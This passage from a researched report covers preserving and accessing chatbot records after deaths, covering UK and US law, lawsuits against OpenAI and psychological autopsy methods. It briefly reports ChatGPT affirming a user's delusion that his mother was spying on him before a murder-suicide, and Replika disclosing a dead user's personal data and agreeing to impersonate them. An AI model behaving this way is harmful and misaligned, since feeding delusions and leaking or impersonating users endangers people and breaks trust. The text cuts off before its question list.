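The House of Lords argued over the exceptions in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned with bereaved parents, accepted that the law should leave out children who die in road accidents or of illness in hospital. But she thought the "no purpose" exception was too broad because it relied on the judgment of coroners, who in her view had repeatedly underestimated how fast data disappear and how much they might reveal. She also objected to the six-month period. She told the Lords that about 45% of inquests take longer than six months and 18% take more than a year, so parents would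 have to keep track of the deadline and hope that nobody forgot to extend the notice.

Baroness Levitt, the minister, replied that automatic notices would preserve far more data, including data about the people the child had talked to. She said that keeping their messages when the child's online life had no bearing on the death could breach Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. She argued that the six months were for deciding whether the data were relevant and did not have to cover the whole inquest. Coroners could simply decide to extend the period, she said, and should do so if in doubt. She described the exception as covering online activity that was "clearly irrelevant". Kidron answered that those words would have been perfect in the bill, but the Act does not include them.

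Levitt's concern for third parties is serious, and M.'s friend is the kind of person she had in mind. But a locked copy that nobody reads does third parties little harm, while wrongly deciding that data are irrelevant can destroy evidence for good. Coroners will have to judge relevance in the first week, usually before anyone has examined a device. The wording Kidron wanted would have reduced the risk with few drawbacks. Levitt is right that most coroners should know within six months whether they need the data, but if a coroner says nothing by then, the data are deleted. Requiring services to keep the data until the coroner releases them would prevent this, though some coroners would then forget to release data about living people.

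Kidron also proposed requiring police to treat online harm as a primary line of inquiry when a child dies, and to examine devices forensically as soon as possible. The government preferred to leave this to police guidance, which can change as technology does. If Gloucestershire Police had followed such a rule in 2022, they would probably have found more on Julian's devices, but TikTok could still have refused their request.

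### Whether the notices cover chatbots

About eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). But the Online Safety Act was written for social media and search engines, and it does not cover every chatbot.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and it does not generate pornographic content. A simple companion app could meet all three conditions. ChatGPT can search the web, so at least part of it may be inside the Act. A service where users publish characters for others to talk to is probably inside it too. It is less clear whether a notice to a company that counts as a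 search service would preserve private conversations in which the chatbot never searched for anything.

While the bill was going through Parliament, ministers acknowledged that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to chatbots (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act gives the government power to extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services, but as of June 2026 ministers had not used it, and chatbots outside the law remain outside until they do. Ofcom can also send preservation notices to "certain others" besides the services it must notify (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2025), but it would be risky to assume that this includes an unregulated chatbot company. When a child who used a chatbot dies, the coroner should request a notice and also write to the company directly.

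### The American route

In the United States, investigators ask the company directly to preserve records. When an American government body makes such a request, a federal statute requires online providers to keep their existing records while that body obtains a warrant or other legal order. Under OpenAI's government request policy (2026), the company will preserve a user's data for up to 90 days after a valid request, and for another 90 if investigators ask again. OpenAI warns that the records may otherwise be lost.

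That makes 180 days in all, about as long as the initial period under Jools' Law, but the policy allows only one extension. The bigger difference is who has to act, because in a suspected suicide the police may conclude within days that there was no crime, and then nobody entitled to make the request has much reason to make it.

Families cannot use this route because the policy excludes private litigants, but their lawyer can write to the company warning of a possible lawsuit. A company that expects to be sued must keep the relevant evidence, and American courts can penalise it for failing to do so. This protects families who are thinking of suing and have found a lawyer. Parents like Sophie Rottenberg's, who decided not to sue, have a weaker claim to the company's help.

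OpenAI may also notify a user of a preservation request when it thinks the circumstances warrant it. If the user is dead, a relative who checks their inbox could see the notice. Investigators who suspect that someone in the household might delete the account should ask the company not to send the notice.

### M. was an adult

In the invented case, M. was 19, so the coroner cannot get a data preservation notice, and Jools' Law would not change that. *Guidance 46* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2024) confirms that the coroner can demand existing documents about an adult's death, but no equivalent notice would make the company keep them while the coroner decides what to ask for.

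An age limit of 18 is hard to justify when so many of the known cases concern adults. Automatic notices for every adult death would cover an enormous amount of other people's data. A power to request a notice in particular cases, such as when a relative reports recent chatbot use, would cover far less.

Suppose M. had a temporary chat with ChatGPT on 10 February, deleted an ordinary conversation on 20 February, and died on 1 March. Any copy of the temporary chat could be gone by 12 March, and the deleted conversation by 22 March. The coroner should write to OpenAI within a week of the death. British users deal with OpenAI's American company because its Irish one serves only the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The American statute does not oblige OpenAI to act on a British coroner's request, so the coroner would depend on the company's cooperation.

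The coroner should also take the laptop and have a specialist copy and seal its contents without reading the conversations. Either parent could delete the account if they had M.'s phone or email. The father might do so to protect his privacy, and the mother might do so by accident while closing subscriptions. Both should agree in writing to leave the account alone.

The father may object even to a sealed copy, because a court could later order someone to open it. The coroner can reduce that risk by setting a date to review whether to keep the copy and telling both parents who can open it in the meantime.

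## Getting lawful access to the records

A relative with the dead person's unlocked laptop can often read the conversations the same day. Getting the same text from the company may require a court order and take a year, and it may still fail. The laptop is property that somebody inherits, but the company's copy probably counts as private messages, which US law forbids the company to disclose except in a few listed situations.

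### The copy on the device

The person administering the estate can normally open the device and read its files. Using a browser that is still signed in to ChatGPT is legally less clear, because the conversations it displays are the company's copy. British and American computer misuse laws prohibit unauthorised access to an account and have no general exception for relatives. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge a grieving mother, but an executor is in a stronger legal position than a relative who guesses the password.

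Nobody reading a live account should type anything into it, because a new message becomes part of the conversation log and may change what the system has stored about the user. The system record is not on the device, and only the company can supply it.

### What the companies offer relatives

OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* says that after an account holder dies, relatives who cannot get into the person's email can still ask support staff to look into recurring charges or delete the account. The page gives them no way to ask for the conversations, and deleting the account would destroy that evidence.

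Google's Inactive Account Manager lets users choose in advance which data to share, and with whom, once their account has gone unused for a set time. However, according to an essay on the personal website veda.ng, Google's public help pages do not list the memory of its chatbot, Gemini, among the data that can be shared this way, and OpenAI has no such setting. The crisis alerts that OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) do not fill this gap, because agreeing that a friend may receive a warning does not mean agreeing that the friend may read all of the user's conversations after the user dies.

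Anthropic's *Deleting Claude accounts* explains how a logged-in user can delete an account, but the company seems to have published nothing for relatives. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025), a review of how chatbot companies treat dead users' data, reports that Character.AI's policy let users request deletion of their chats but gave no clear timetable for data the company kept for legal or safety reasons.

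The same researchers sent two chatbots requests about dead users. ChatGPT refused to disclose personal data and referred them to the company. Replika, a companion app, disclosed sensitive personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the dead person. These tests were preliminary, but a relative who gets no help from support staff may well ask the chatbot, and its answers, including those about company policy, may be wrong or made up.

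### Whether American law protects chatbot conversations

The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages to reveal the contents, except in listed circumstances, such as when police have a warrant or the user consents. The exceptions don't include civil subpoenas, the orders lawyers use to obtain evidence for a lawsuit. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) concludes that the Act therefore probably prevents chatbot companies from handing over conversations in response to a civil subpoena, but notes that no known reported decision addresses the point.

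It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbot conversations because Congress had in mind people writing to each other. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act doesn't require a human recipient, pointing out that courts have treated what people send to websites as electronic communications for more than twenty years. She thinks the Act covers the chatbot's replies as well as the user's prompts. A federal agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a template for email. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel where lawyers mostly agreed that the Act applies but acknowledged that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

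Another route to the records comes from a California appeal court, which held that the Act does not cover Snap and Meta because they access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. A man charged with murdering his brother had sought the brother's social media messages for his defence, and both companies refused. Lawfare has criticised the court's theory as novel. If the theory is right, it probably applies to ChatGPT too, since OpenAI by default may use consumers' conversations to improve its models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists the case as pending before California's Supreme Court. The Chamber, a business lobby, has urged that court to hold that the Act covers such companies.

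The Act also lets a provider disclose a message with the consent of its intended recipient. If OpenAI itself is the intended recipient of a prompt, it could arguably give that consent, and the Act would not prevent it from showing a family the log. No court seems to have ruled on this either.

### The estate's representative

The Act allows disclosure with the user's consent, but a dead user cannot give it. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts decided that the administrators of a man's estate could consent for him to the release of his emails. However, consent permits a provider to disclose records without requiring it to. A federal judge in California made that clear in 2012, in a case much like those this review procedure covers. A woman had died in Manchester, and her family, who disputed that it was suicide, wanted her Facebook messages as evidence of her state of mind. The judge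 refused to order Facebook to produce them, but added that it was free to accept the family's consent and hand them over voluntarily.

Nearly every American state has since adopted some version of a model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, usually called RUFADAA. It tells a company whose instructions to follow when a user dies:

1. the user's choice in the company's own online tool, if it has one;
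2. otherwise, the user's will or another written instruction;
3. otherwise, the company's terms of service.

To get the contents of messages, the estate's representative must also show that the user consented to disclosure, or get a court order. Few 19-year-olds have written a will, and OpenAI has no online tool for recording consent, so most young users will have left none. A judge can still order disclosure after finding it reasonably necessary to administer the estate. That is easier to show when the representative is looking for a bank account than when they are trying to find out why the user died, though a lawsuit brought on behalf of the estate might qualify.

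RUFADAA makes it easier to obtain everything other than the contents of messages. Unless the user objected, the representative can obtain a catalogue showing when the person wrote messages, along with other digital property. The law uses the Stored Communications Act's definition of a message, so if a conversation with ChatGPT is not a communication under that 1986 Act, it is probably ordinary digital property, and the estate can obtain it without showing that the user consented. Bereaved families would benefit most from this reading, although it gives living users the least protection.

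England has no equivalent law for online accounts, but its law on medical records would be a better model. Under the Access to Health Records Act 1990, a dead patient's representative can apply to see the records, as can anyone who may have a claim arising from the death. Patients can refuse this in advance by having a note added to their records. The record holder can leave out material irrelevant to a claim and information about other people. It is strange that a family can get a psychiatrist's notes this way but not the conversations the patient may have had with a chatbot instead of a psychiatrist.

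### Warrants, coroners' orders and subpoenas

OpenAI's policy on government requests requires American police to get a warrant, or its equivalent, for a user's conversations, but only a subpoena or court order for other user information. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that mentions subpoenas, court orders and warrants together, so the protection may depend on which chatbot someone used.

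The police get a warrant by persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. Suicide is not a crime, so once they have ruled out foul play they usually have no grounds for a warrant. A killing can justify one even when the killer is dead. According to *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026), the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* weakened the argument that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system, though the decision never mentions AI. This matters most to living suspects, because they can ask a court to exclude evidence, while a dead user has no trial at which anyone could object.

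OpenAI can also give the authorities data without a warrant if doing so could prevent a death or serious injury. After a suicide, this applies only if somebody else is in danger, for example if the log contains signs that a friend is also planning suicide.

Many American coroners and medical examiners can issue subpoenas. Under OpenAI's policy, a subpoena should get them the dates of use and account details but not the conversations. A coroner in England and Wales can fine people up to £1,000 for refusing to produce documents, but neither that coroner nor one in British Columbia can compel OpenAI's American company to produce them. Under its policy, OpenAI may respond to foreign legal process in some cases, if American law allows. Otherwise it directs foreign officials to treaties and similar channels between governments, which mostly serve criminal investigations. An agreement in force since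 2022 lets British authorities send orders directly to American companies, but only about serious crime. The police could use it if they suspected a human of encouraging the suicide, which is a serious crime. A coroner investigating a suicide where no crime is suspected could not use it, but if a child has died, Ofcom can demand information on the coroner's behalf.

This leaves the coroner dependent on the company's voluntary cooperation, which is easier to get for some records than for others. The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of messages, which do not include the model version, the dates of use, or a record that OpenAI suspended an account. Safety flags are harder to classify, because a flag for self-harm reveals something about what the person wrote. When the family already has the conversations on a laptop, the coroner can request only the system record, which the company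 has much less legal reason to refuse.

Under the civil policy that OpenAI (2026) published in April, private litigants can request American user data only through the Santa Clara Superior Court or the federal court for Northern California. A family in Ohio must have a California court reissue its subpoena and then deliver it to OpenAI's registered agent, since the company does not accept requests by email or post. The request should include the account's email address, because OpenAI may be unable to find an account from a name or phone number. OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosing anything, where legally possible. If the user has died, perhaps nobody will see the notice, and the policy does not mention the estate. OpenAI should send the notice to the estate's representative, who could object on the dead person's behalf.

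When the user's side is already part of the lawsuit, OpenAI may object that the lawyers have not first tried to get the conversations from that side. Colorado Lawyer also recommends asking the user's side first, because the Stored Communications Act restricts only providers. Courts have ordered people to produce messages that they could get from their provider, or to consent to the provider releasing them. If the user is dead, the lawyers would presumably ask the estate's representative.

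### Europe and the German ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't cover dead people's data, so member states can make their own rules. Italy lets relatives exercise a dead person's data rights for family reasons that deserve protection, and in 2021 a Milan court ordered Apple to help two parents recover their son's data. France lets people leave instructions for what happens to their data after they die. An Italian family would deal with OpenAI's Irish company, so it may have a better chance of getting the records than a British family would.

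Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result through inheritance law. A 15-year-old girl died in 2012, and her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether it was suicide. Facebook had turned her account into a memorial page, which locked her mother out even though she had the password. In July 2018 the court ruled for the parents. It reasoned that heirs take over the dead person's contracts, including the one with Facebook, and that they inherit letters and diaries however intimate these are. Facebook then sent the parents a memory stick with a document of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court ruled that this was not enough and that the parents must be able to look around the account as their daughter had.

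The reasoning about contracts would cover a chatbot account. But the court also had to consider the girl's friends, whose messages her parents would now read. It reasoned partly that people who send a message to an account know they cannot control who eventually sees it. M.'s invented friend told M. something in confidence, and M. typed it into a chatbot. Because the friend sent nothing to any account, a German court would need a different justification for letting the heirs read that passage.

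### Should the dead have privacy?

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Edina Harbinja argued in 2013 that the law neglects the privacy of the dead. In later work, Harbinja based the case for protecting it on autonomy. A will lets people decide what happens to their money after death, and she sees no good reason to give them less say over their secrets, which may matter more to them. Another argument doesn't depend on the dead having interests. People who expect their parents to read everything may stop confiding, including some who are in danger and have told nobody else.

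The oldest objection to protecting the privacy of the dead is that they cannot be harmed, because nobody is left to suffer. Defenders reply that defeating a person's wishes after death wrongs the person who held them while alive. Most people think it is wrong to break a promise to the dying, even if nobody finds out. A more practical objection is that secrecy for the dead can harm the living. Parents may never learn what happened, and protecting a killer's privacy can keep evidence from the victim's family. Someone also has to enforce the dead person's rights, usually a relative, whose own interests may conflict with those rights.

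Van Kempen and colleagues want chatbot companies to adopt verifiable deletion of personal data after a death or a period of inactivity. This would be a mistake as a default because, after a suicide, it would erase the person's chat log before anyone thought to ask for it. It would also treat people who never considered the question as if they had chosen secrecy. A clear instruction deserves much more weight. If someone wrote that their parents must never read their chats, the parents should not read them and no newspaper should print them. A coroner should still be able to read them, just as a coroner can order a post-mortem examination against the wishes of the family or the dead person.

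### The Soelberg and Adams estates

Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate has no account to inherit. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* reported that First County Bank, her executor, sued OpenAI in December 2025. The lawsuit relies heavily on videos that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, posted of his conversations with the chatbot. The videos show it affirming his belief that she was spying on him, but Collins and colleagues report that the public chats include no specific discussion of killing her or himself. Any such discussion would be in the chats that nobody outside OpenAI is known to have read.

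The bank alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full history, citing a separate confidentiality agreement, according to TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025). OpenAI said at the time that it would review the filings, but did not explain the refusal. The missing conversations may be damning, but a company worried about the Stored Communications Act would also refuse to release them, whatever they contained.

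RUFADAA doesn't help the bank, because it serves the user's representatives, and the user was Soelberg. Emily Lyons, the administrator of his estate, can most plausibly consent for him. She is also suing OpenAI. She blames the chatbot for both deaths, and her lawyers, Hagens Berman, quote his conversations in her complaint. She has reasons to want the whole log, but she may also have reasons to keep it from the bank, since it could strengthen a claim against the estate. The victim's family may therefore need the estate's permission to find out what Soelberg wrote about the victim.

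OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because it was so similar to the bank's case in state court. The company complained of forum shopping and of two attempts to recover money for the same events, The Answer San Diego reported. Judge Richard Seeborg refused the request on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The case has since moved to another federal judge, William Orrick.

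The ruling doesn't settle who may read the log. Two courts can now set different rules for the same conversations, so a passage that one judge seals might be disclosed in the other case. According to the court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases JCCP 5431 Order Re* (2026), the state case is part of the San Francisco group, which OpenAI wanted and both the bank and Adam Raine's father opposed. One privacy advantage of grouping is that a single judge can set the same confidentiality rules for every family in the group.

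A victim's estate should not need the consent of the killer's estate to obtain the chat log. A judge could read the log privately and release the passages that mention the victim or the violence, while keeping the rest of Soelberg's conversations private. This would require either amending the 1986 Act or a ruling that it does not cover chatbots.

### What a company can demand from a family

Once a family sues, the company can request records from the family too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked Adam Raine's parents for a full list of the people who attended his memorial service. OpenAI also requested videos, photographs and eulogies, according to Above the Law, a legal news site. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

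The request for memorial records has a legal rationale, as even Above the Law's scathing article concedes. If the family claims that ChatGPT isolated Adam from the people around him, the company is entitled to test that claim, and people who attended his memorial probably knew him. A eulogy may also describe his last months. In a wrongful death case, the defence can also ask about the parents' relationship with their child, because they are seeking compensation for its loss.

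But attendance at a memorial is poor evidence of whether someone was isolated, because a schoolboy's memorial can draw a crowd even if he had nobody to talk to. Photographs of the mourners are even weaker evidence. Most people on the list would have nothing useful to say, and some would be teenagers, who would then have reason to fear a call from the company's lawyers. The company could get nearly everything it legitimately needs by asking the parents to name the friends, relatives and teachers who knew Adam best, and then questioning a few of them.

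The usual remedy is a protective order, which limits what one side must hand over or what the other may do with it. California judges can issue one to prevent unwarranted annoyance, embarrassment or oppression. The state's constitution also protects privacy against private companies, so a judge must weigh any serious intrusion on privacy, including the mourners', against the need for the evidence. For records of a memorial, a sensible order would withhold the attendance list and photographs from the company. It would let the company's outside lawyers read the eulogies, but not its employees or publicity staff.

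Such an order does little to protect a family's privacy once it allows disclosure. The copyright litigation against OpenAI suggests what judges consider adequate protection for chat logs. The court ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, including apparently irrelevant ones. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court relied on three safeguards: a reduction from tens of billions of logs, de-identification and a protective order. The first two don't help a family, because its case concerns one log and everyone in the courtroom knows who wrote it. The protective order keeps documents out of the newspapers while the lawyers prepare, but the opposing lawyers can still read them, and anything they use at trial normally becomes public unless the judge finds a strong reason to seal it.

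### An access ladder for M.

In the invented case, M. left no will, spouse or children. Under English law the parents inherit equally, and either of them can apply to administer the estate. If the mother applies first, she could consent to OpenAI releasing records, and the father might not hear about it until afterwards. The coroner should tell both parents before relying on consent from either.

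The coroner has the laptop containing the conversations and needs only the system record from OpenAI. Access can then proceed in steps, and the coroner should be able to explain at each new step why the previous one was not enough.

| Step | Who sees it | What they see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | M.'s email address and date of death | To find the account |
| 2 | Coroner | Dates of use, model versions, flags and account actions | To learn what the laptop cannot show |
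| 3 | One reader from outside the family | The whole log | To find what bears on the death |
| 4 | Coroner | The relevant passages, with names | To establish the facts |
| 5 | Both parents | The same passages, without the friend's name or confidences | To correct mistakes and ask questions |
| 6 | OpenAI | Only the passages in which its replies matter | To answer criticism and fix faults |
| 7 | A confidential national inquiry | Whether M. used a chatbot, how recently and for what, without any text | To count patterns across deaths |

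The father will resist the fifth step, but it also protects him. Coroners' rules in England and Wales entitle close relatives to see relevant documents, and let the coroner withhold irrelevant ones and black out parts of others. So the father can read what M. wrote about him and reply before the hearing. The reader withholds the months of complaints about the separation that have no bearing on the death. The parents will probably recognise the friend even with the name removed. If so, the coroner should warn the friend before the parents see anything.

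OpenAI comes sixth because it needs to see the least. If the coroner thinks the company's chatbot may have contributed to the death, OpenAI can ask for the same formal status as the parents, which would let it see more. The coroner should then release the additional passages one at a time and give reasons for doing so.

The mother could undo all this by suing in California, where OpenAI's lawyers would ask for the whole log and probably get it. Her own lawyer should tell her that before she files, and the father should also be told by then, as he would have little power to stop it. The laptop will become a problem sooner, because the coroner has to return it to the estate when the inquest ends. The parents own the estate in equal shares, and they disagree about whether to read what is on the laptop. They could agree beforehand that a solicitor will keep it sealed for a year, and that neither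 will open it without telling the other.

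## Interviewing the bereaved

The log on M.'s laptop contains what M. typed, but it can't show whether M. was sleeping, had stopped seeing people or had told anyone else the same things. People who knew M. can answer some of these questions. Researchers have been asking such questions after suicides since the 1950s. The method, called psychological autopsy, grew out of two projects that began at almost the same time.

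### Los Angeles and St Louis

In 1957 Theodore Curphey, the coroner of Los Angeles County, asked Edwin Shneidman and his colleagues at the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, including Norman Farberow and Robert Litman, for help with deaths he could not classify. A death is equivocal if investigators cannot choose between categories such as accident and suicide, often because nobody knows whether the person meant to die. In *The Psychological Autopsy*, Shneidman describes a psychological autopsy as a way to clarify the nature of a death by focusing on its psychological side. Investigators used the procedure after Marilyn Monroe died in 1962 and concluded that her death was probably suicide. Later, investigators also used it when families disputed a finding of suicide (Weinberger and Gross, 2013).

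In St Louis, Eli Robins and George Murphy studied 134 deaths from May 1956 to May 1957 that they already knew were suicides. They asked relatives, doctors, co-workers and even landladies a few hundred set questions, according to Outlook's *The Question of Suicide*. *The Communication of Suicidal Intent*, which came out of this work, reports that 69% of the dead had communicated suicidal ideas, usually repeatedly and to several people, and that 41% had said outright that they intended to kill themselves. So the people around someone who dies often have much of the evidence, though no one person may have all of it. When interviews turn up no such communication, as with the other 31%, a chat log might now contain suicidal thoughts that the person told nobody about.

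Most later research has followed the St Louis study in looking for risk factors, often by comparing people who died with similar people who did not. A review, *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* (2003), called the method the most direct way then available to examine how particular antecedents relate to suicide. Investigators of AI-involved deaths may need the method for both purposes. A coroner may have to decide whether someone meant to die, while a national inquiry would want to know whether chatbot use is more common among people who die than among similar people who don't.

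### Whom to ask

*A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* (Chachamovich, Haggarty and colleagues, 2013) gives one of the fullest accounts of the procedure. It covered all 120 suicides by Inuit in Nunavut, a territory in the Canadian Arctic, from 2003 to 2006, and 120 living people for comparison. The researchers held 279 interviews about the people who had died, or 2.3 per death, almost exactly the St Louis average. The informants included 66 friends, 57 mothers and only 22 fathers.

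Parents are usually the best source on childhood, but a sibling or friend may know about drug use or relationships that a young person kept from them. *Identification of Behavioral, Clinical, and Psychological Antecedents of Acute Stimulant Poisoning* reports that interviewers in San Francisco found families good sources on childhood but less reliable on recent drug use. Confiding in a chatbot is also recent and private, so M.'s friend may know more about it than either parent. A review of the method's weaknesses, *Is there still a place for psychological autopsy in suicide research?* (2024), recommends including modern communication channels and what it calls "invisible informants", who might include someone M. knew only through an online game.

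Investigators should interview informants separately. *Completed Suicide With Violent and Non-violent Methods by the Elderly* describes how researchers in rural China interviewed a relative and a friend or neighbour at the same time in different places, to keep them from influencing each other and to make it harder for a family to hide things. This arrangement would suit separated parents well.

### The first letter

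In Quebec, the coroner's office writes to the family, a research assistant telephones, and a mental health clinician then explains the study. *Comparing Childhood Characteristics of Adopted and Non-adopted Individuals Deceased by Suicide* (Ligier, Body Lawson et al., 2022) reports that about 75% of the relatives whom the coroner refers agree to take part. In a Norwegian study of deaths under 16, parents had to answer a letter to take part, and researchers sent only one reminder. They enrolled the parents of 42 of 91 children, or 46% (Freuchen, Kjelsberg and Grøholt, *Suicide or accident?*, 2012). Requiring a reply probably lowered participation, but the delay may have too, since some of the children had died more than ten years earlier.

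Recruiting relatives can depend heavily on who introduces the researchers. *Suicide among adults aged 30–49*, a Hong Kong study, recruited informants for 41% of the cases it found through the forensic pathology service and 10% of those found through the coroner's court. Officials can also refuse on a family's behalf. In Ireland, one of three coroners withdrew consent for researchers to approach relatives, which ruled out more than a third of the cases. Few of the relatives the researchers did reach refused, according to *Psychosocial and psychiatric factors preceding death by suicide*.

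*The ethics of doing nothing. Suicide-bereavement and research* (Omerov, Steineck and colleagues, 2013) describes the most careful published approach to contacting bereaved parents. The Swedish researchers sent parents a letter and telephoned two weeks later, avoiding public holidays and the weeks of the child's birthday and death. Parents could decline by text message, email or answering machine without speaking to anyone, and the callers never tried to change their minds. The letter referred to a sudden death rather than a suicide, in case a parent believed the child had died another way.

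A letter about an AI-involved death should be just as discreet. Someone else in the house may open it, so the interviewer can ask to talk about the person's life and last months and wait until the conversation to mention the chatbot. The letter should probably also avoid the term "psychological autopsy". For *Guiding principles for the implementation of a standardized psychological autopsy*, Balt, Heesen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 47 Dutch professionals, bereaved people and others about introducing the method nationally, and five objected that the term sounds clinical or forensic.

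### Consent

Before asking for consent, the interviewer should explain what the interview is for, how long it will take, who will read the notes and that the person is free to stop. In Nunavut, interviewers asked several times during a session of about two hours whether the person wanted to continue. Informants could choose English or Inuktitut, and those who chose Inuktitut picked their own interpreter. Some relatives declined to be interviewed but did not object to others in the family taking part.

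Chachamovich and colleagues also sought agreement from communities and the territory's government, because a suicide there affects the whole community. Before each visit, they asked the nurse in charge of the health centre about recent deaths and local events, and on arrival they met the police and the mayor or a senior official. A review of a killing in a small town such as Tumbler Ridge would need similar preparation, but telling the mayor about a visit concerning one death would reveal whose death it was. The Nunavut team's visits did not single anyone out because the team was studying every suicide over four years. For a review of one death, it would be safer to ask local health workers what support exists and when to stay away, without naming the family.

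The team had the closest relative sign a separate consent form for the dead person's medical records. Reviewers should also ask for separate consent to read the chat log, because a father may be willing to talk about his child but object to anyone reading the conversations. An English coroner can read a relevant log without his consent, and the form should tell him so, because asking his permission would otherwise mislead him into thinking he could prevent it.

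Interviewers can easily fail to give relatives enough privacy. In *Psychological autopsies*, a study of religious factors in suicide, police were present at 27 of 60 interviews. A parent seems unlikely to admit in front of police to a row the night before the death. In an Irish study, *How suicide-bereaved family members experience the inquest process*, relatives chose the time and place, and 13 of 18 interviews took place at home.

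### How long to wait

The Nunavut team waited at least a year after each death to avoid the first period of grief, and the gap averaged more than three years. Researchers in Quebec and New Brunswick held their interviews 6 to 18 months after the death, according to *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide* (Notredame, Chawky and colleagues, 2020). Ligier's team began interviewing after three or four months.

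Bereaved people seem less worried about early contact than researchers are. *Harmful or Helpful?* (Andriessen, Krysinska and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies of how people bereaved by suicide found taking part in research. In a Hong Kong study, 12% would have liked an earlier interview and under 2% a later one. In a British study, where people had typically waited about two years, 27% would have preferred earlier contact. Swedish researchers interviewed 58 relatives an average of nine weeks after the death, and two weeks later 56 of them viewed the interview positively.

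A review of an AI-involved death can therefore reasonably begin three or four months afterward. The coroner needs account names in the first week to preserve the records, but can get them in a short call to the family without asking about anything else.

### From interview to case summary

Notredame and colleagues studied 303 suicides, interviewing each informant two or three times, for an average of two to three hours. The interviewer asked about background and medical history, then had the informant answer standard psychiatric questions on the dead person's behalf. The last part covered hardships from birth to death in nine areas of life, including family, work, friendships and losses. This format is called semi-structured because the interviewer has set topics but can follow up on whatever the informant raises. Informants marked memorable dates on a visual timeline to help them place other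 events. Interviews can be shorter. Those in a German study, *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, took place by telephone and averaged 77 minutes, with breaks for anyone who wanted them.

The Canadian interviewers checked what they heard against any diaries and the hospital files, which they obtained through the coroner with the family's signed agreement. A chat log could be added to the same timeline, but only after the informant has finished their account, because otherwise they will start fitting their memories to the log.

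The interviewer then wrote a summary of the person's life, and a panel of experts rated how much adversity the person had faced in each five-year period. Panel members rated each period independently, then discussed their ratings and agreed on one. In Nunavut, a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a senior research coordinator checked the interviewer's diagnoses using summaries that colleagues had edited to hide whether the person had died by suicide. Reviewers of AI-involved deaths could adapt this by first giving the panel a summary that leaves out the chatbot.

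The work is also hard on interviewers. The San Francisco staff had no specific training in psychology or bereavement counselling, and informants' grief sometimes overwhelmed them. The team limited each interviewer to one interview a day and three a week, and a psychologist held regular sessions to discuss the interviews.

### What the interviews do to people

A Swedish ethics committee at first rejected a survey of bereaved parents because it saw a great risk that participants would end up in crisis. Omerov's team won on appeal, and 666 of 915 parents returned the questionnaire. Of these, 95% thought the study was valuable and 50% said it had affected them positively. 11% (70 parents) said it had affected them negatively, but half of them also reported a positive effect. Only one parent expected the harm to last, and 25 regretted taking part.

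The interview studies matter more here because sending an interviewer away is harder than putting down a questionnaire. Across the studies that Andriessen and colleagues reviewed, between 2% and 10% of people had a negative experience overall, and between 5% and 22% found the interview upsetting. People could find an interview upsetting without thinking it was a mistake. In one British study, 32% found the interview distressing and 79% found it helpful. In another British study, 18% felt worse than usual straight afterwards, compared with 8% in a Hong Kong study. A month later, only one person in each of those two studies still felt worse.

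These figures are reassuring about people who agree to be interviewed, but those who find the subject unbearable mostly do not take part. For *Risk factors for suicide in Hungary*, researchers invited informants for 262 people who had died. Of the 47 who refused, about 70% were too distressed to talk, and others did not want to speak ill of the dead. A further 21 agreed and then changed their minds. The Nunavut team broke off only one of its 498 interviews because of distress, but it had not contacted some potential informants, on the local nurse's advice. It also did not formally measure how people reacted. Omerov and colleagues found that some severely distressed parents were eager to carry on and needed encouragement to stop, so an interviewer should be ready to end an interview even when the informant wants to continue.

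Investigators should not offer the interview as therapy. The Dutch interviewees thought it might help some people grieve, but most wanted to keep treatment separate. One mother who had taken part in a psychological autopsy said that being listened to helps, but that what a bereaved person needs to say may not be useful to the research.

### Questions about chatbot use

Some of the Dutch interviewees warned that a bereaved person may connect an event with the suicide because the question implies a connection. After so much news coverage, this is a serious danger with chatbots. "When did ChatGPT begin to isolate M.?" assumes that it did. Even "Did M. use ChatGPT a lot?" suggests what the interviewer is hoping to hear. No standard set of questions seems to exist, but for the invented case of M. an interviewer could ask these in order:

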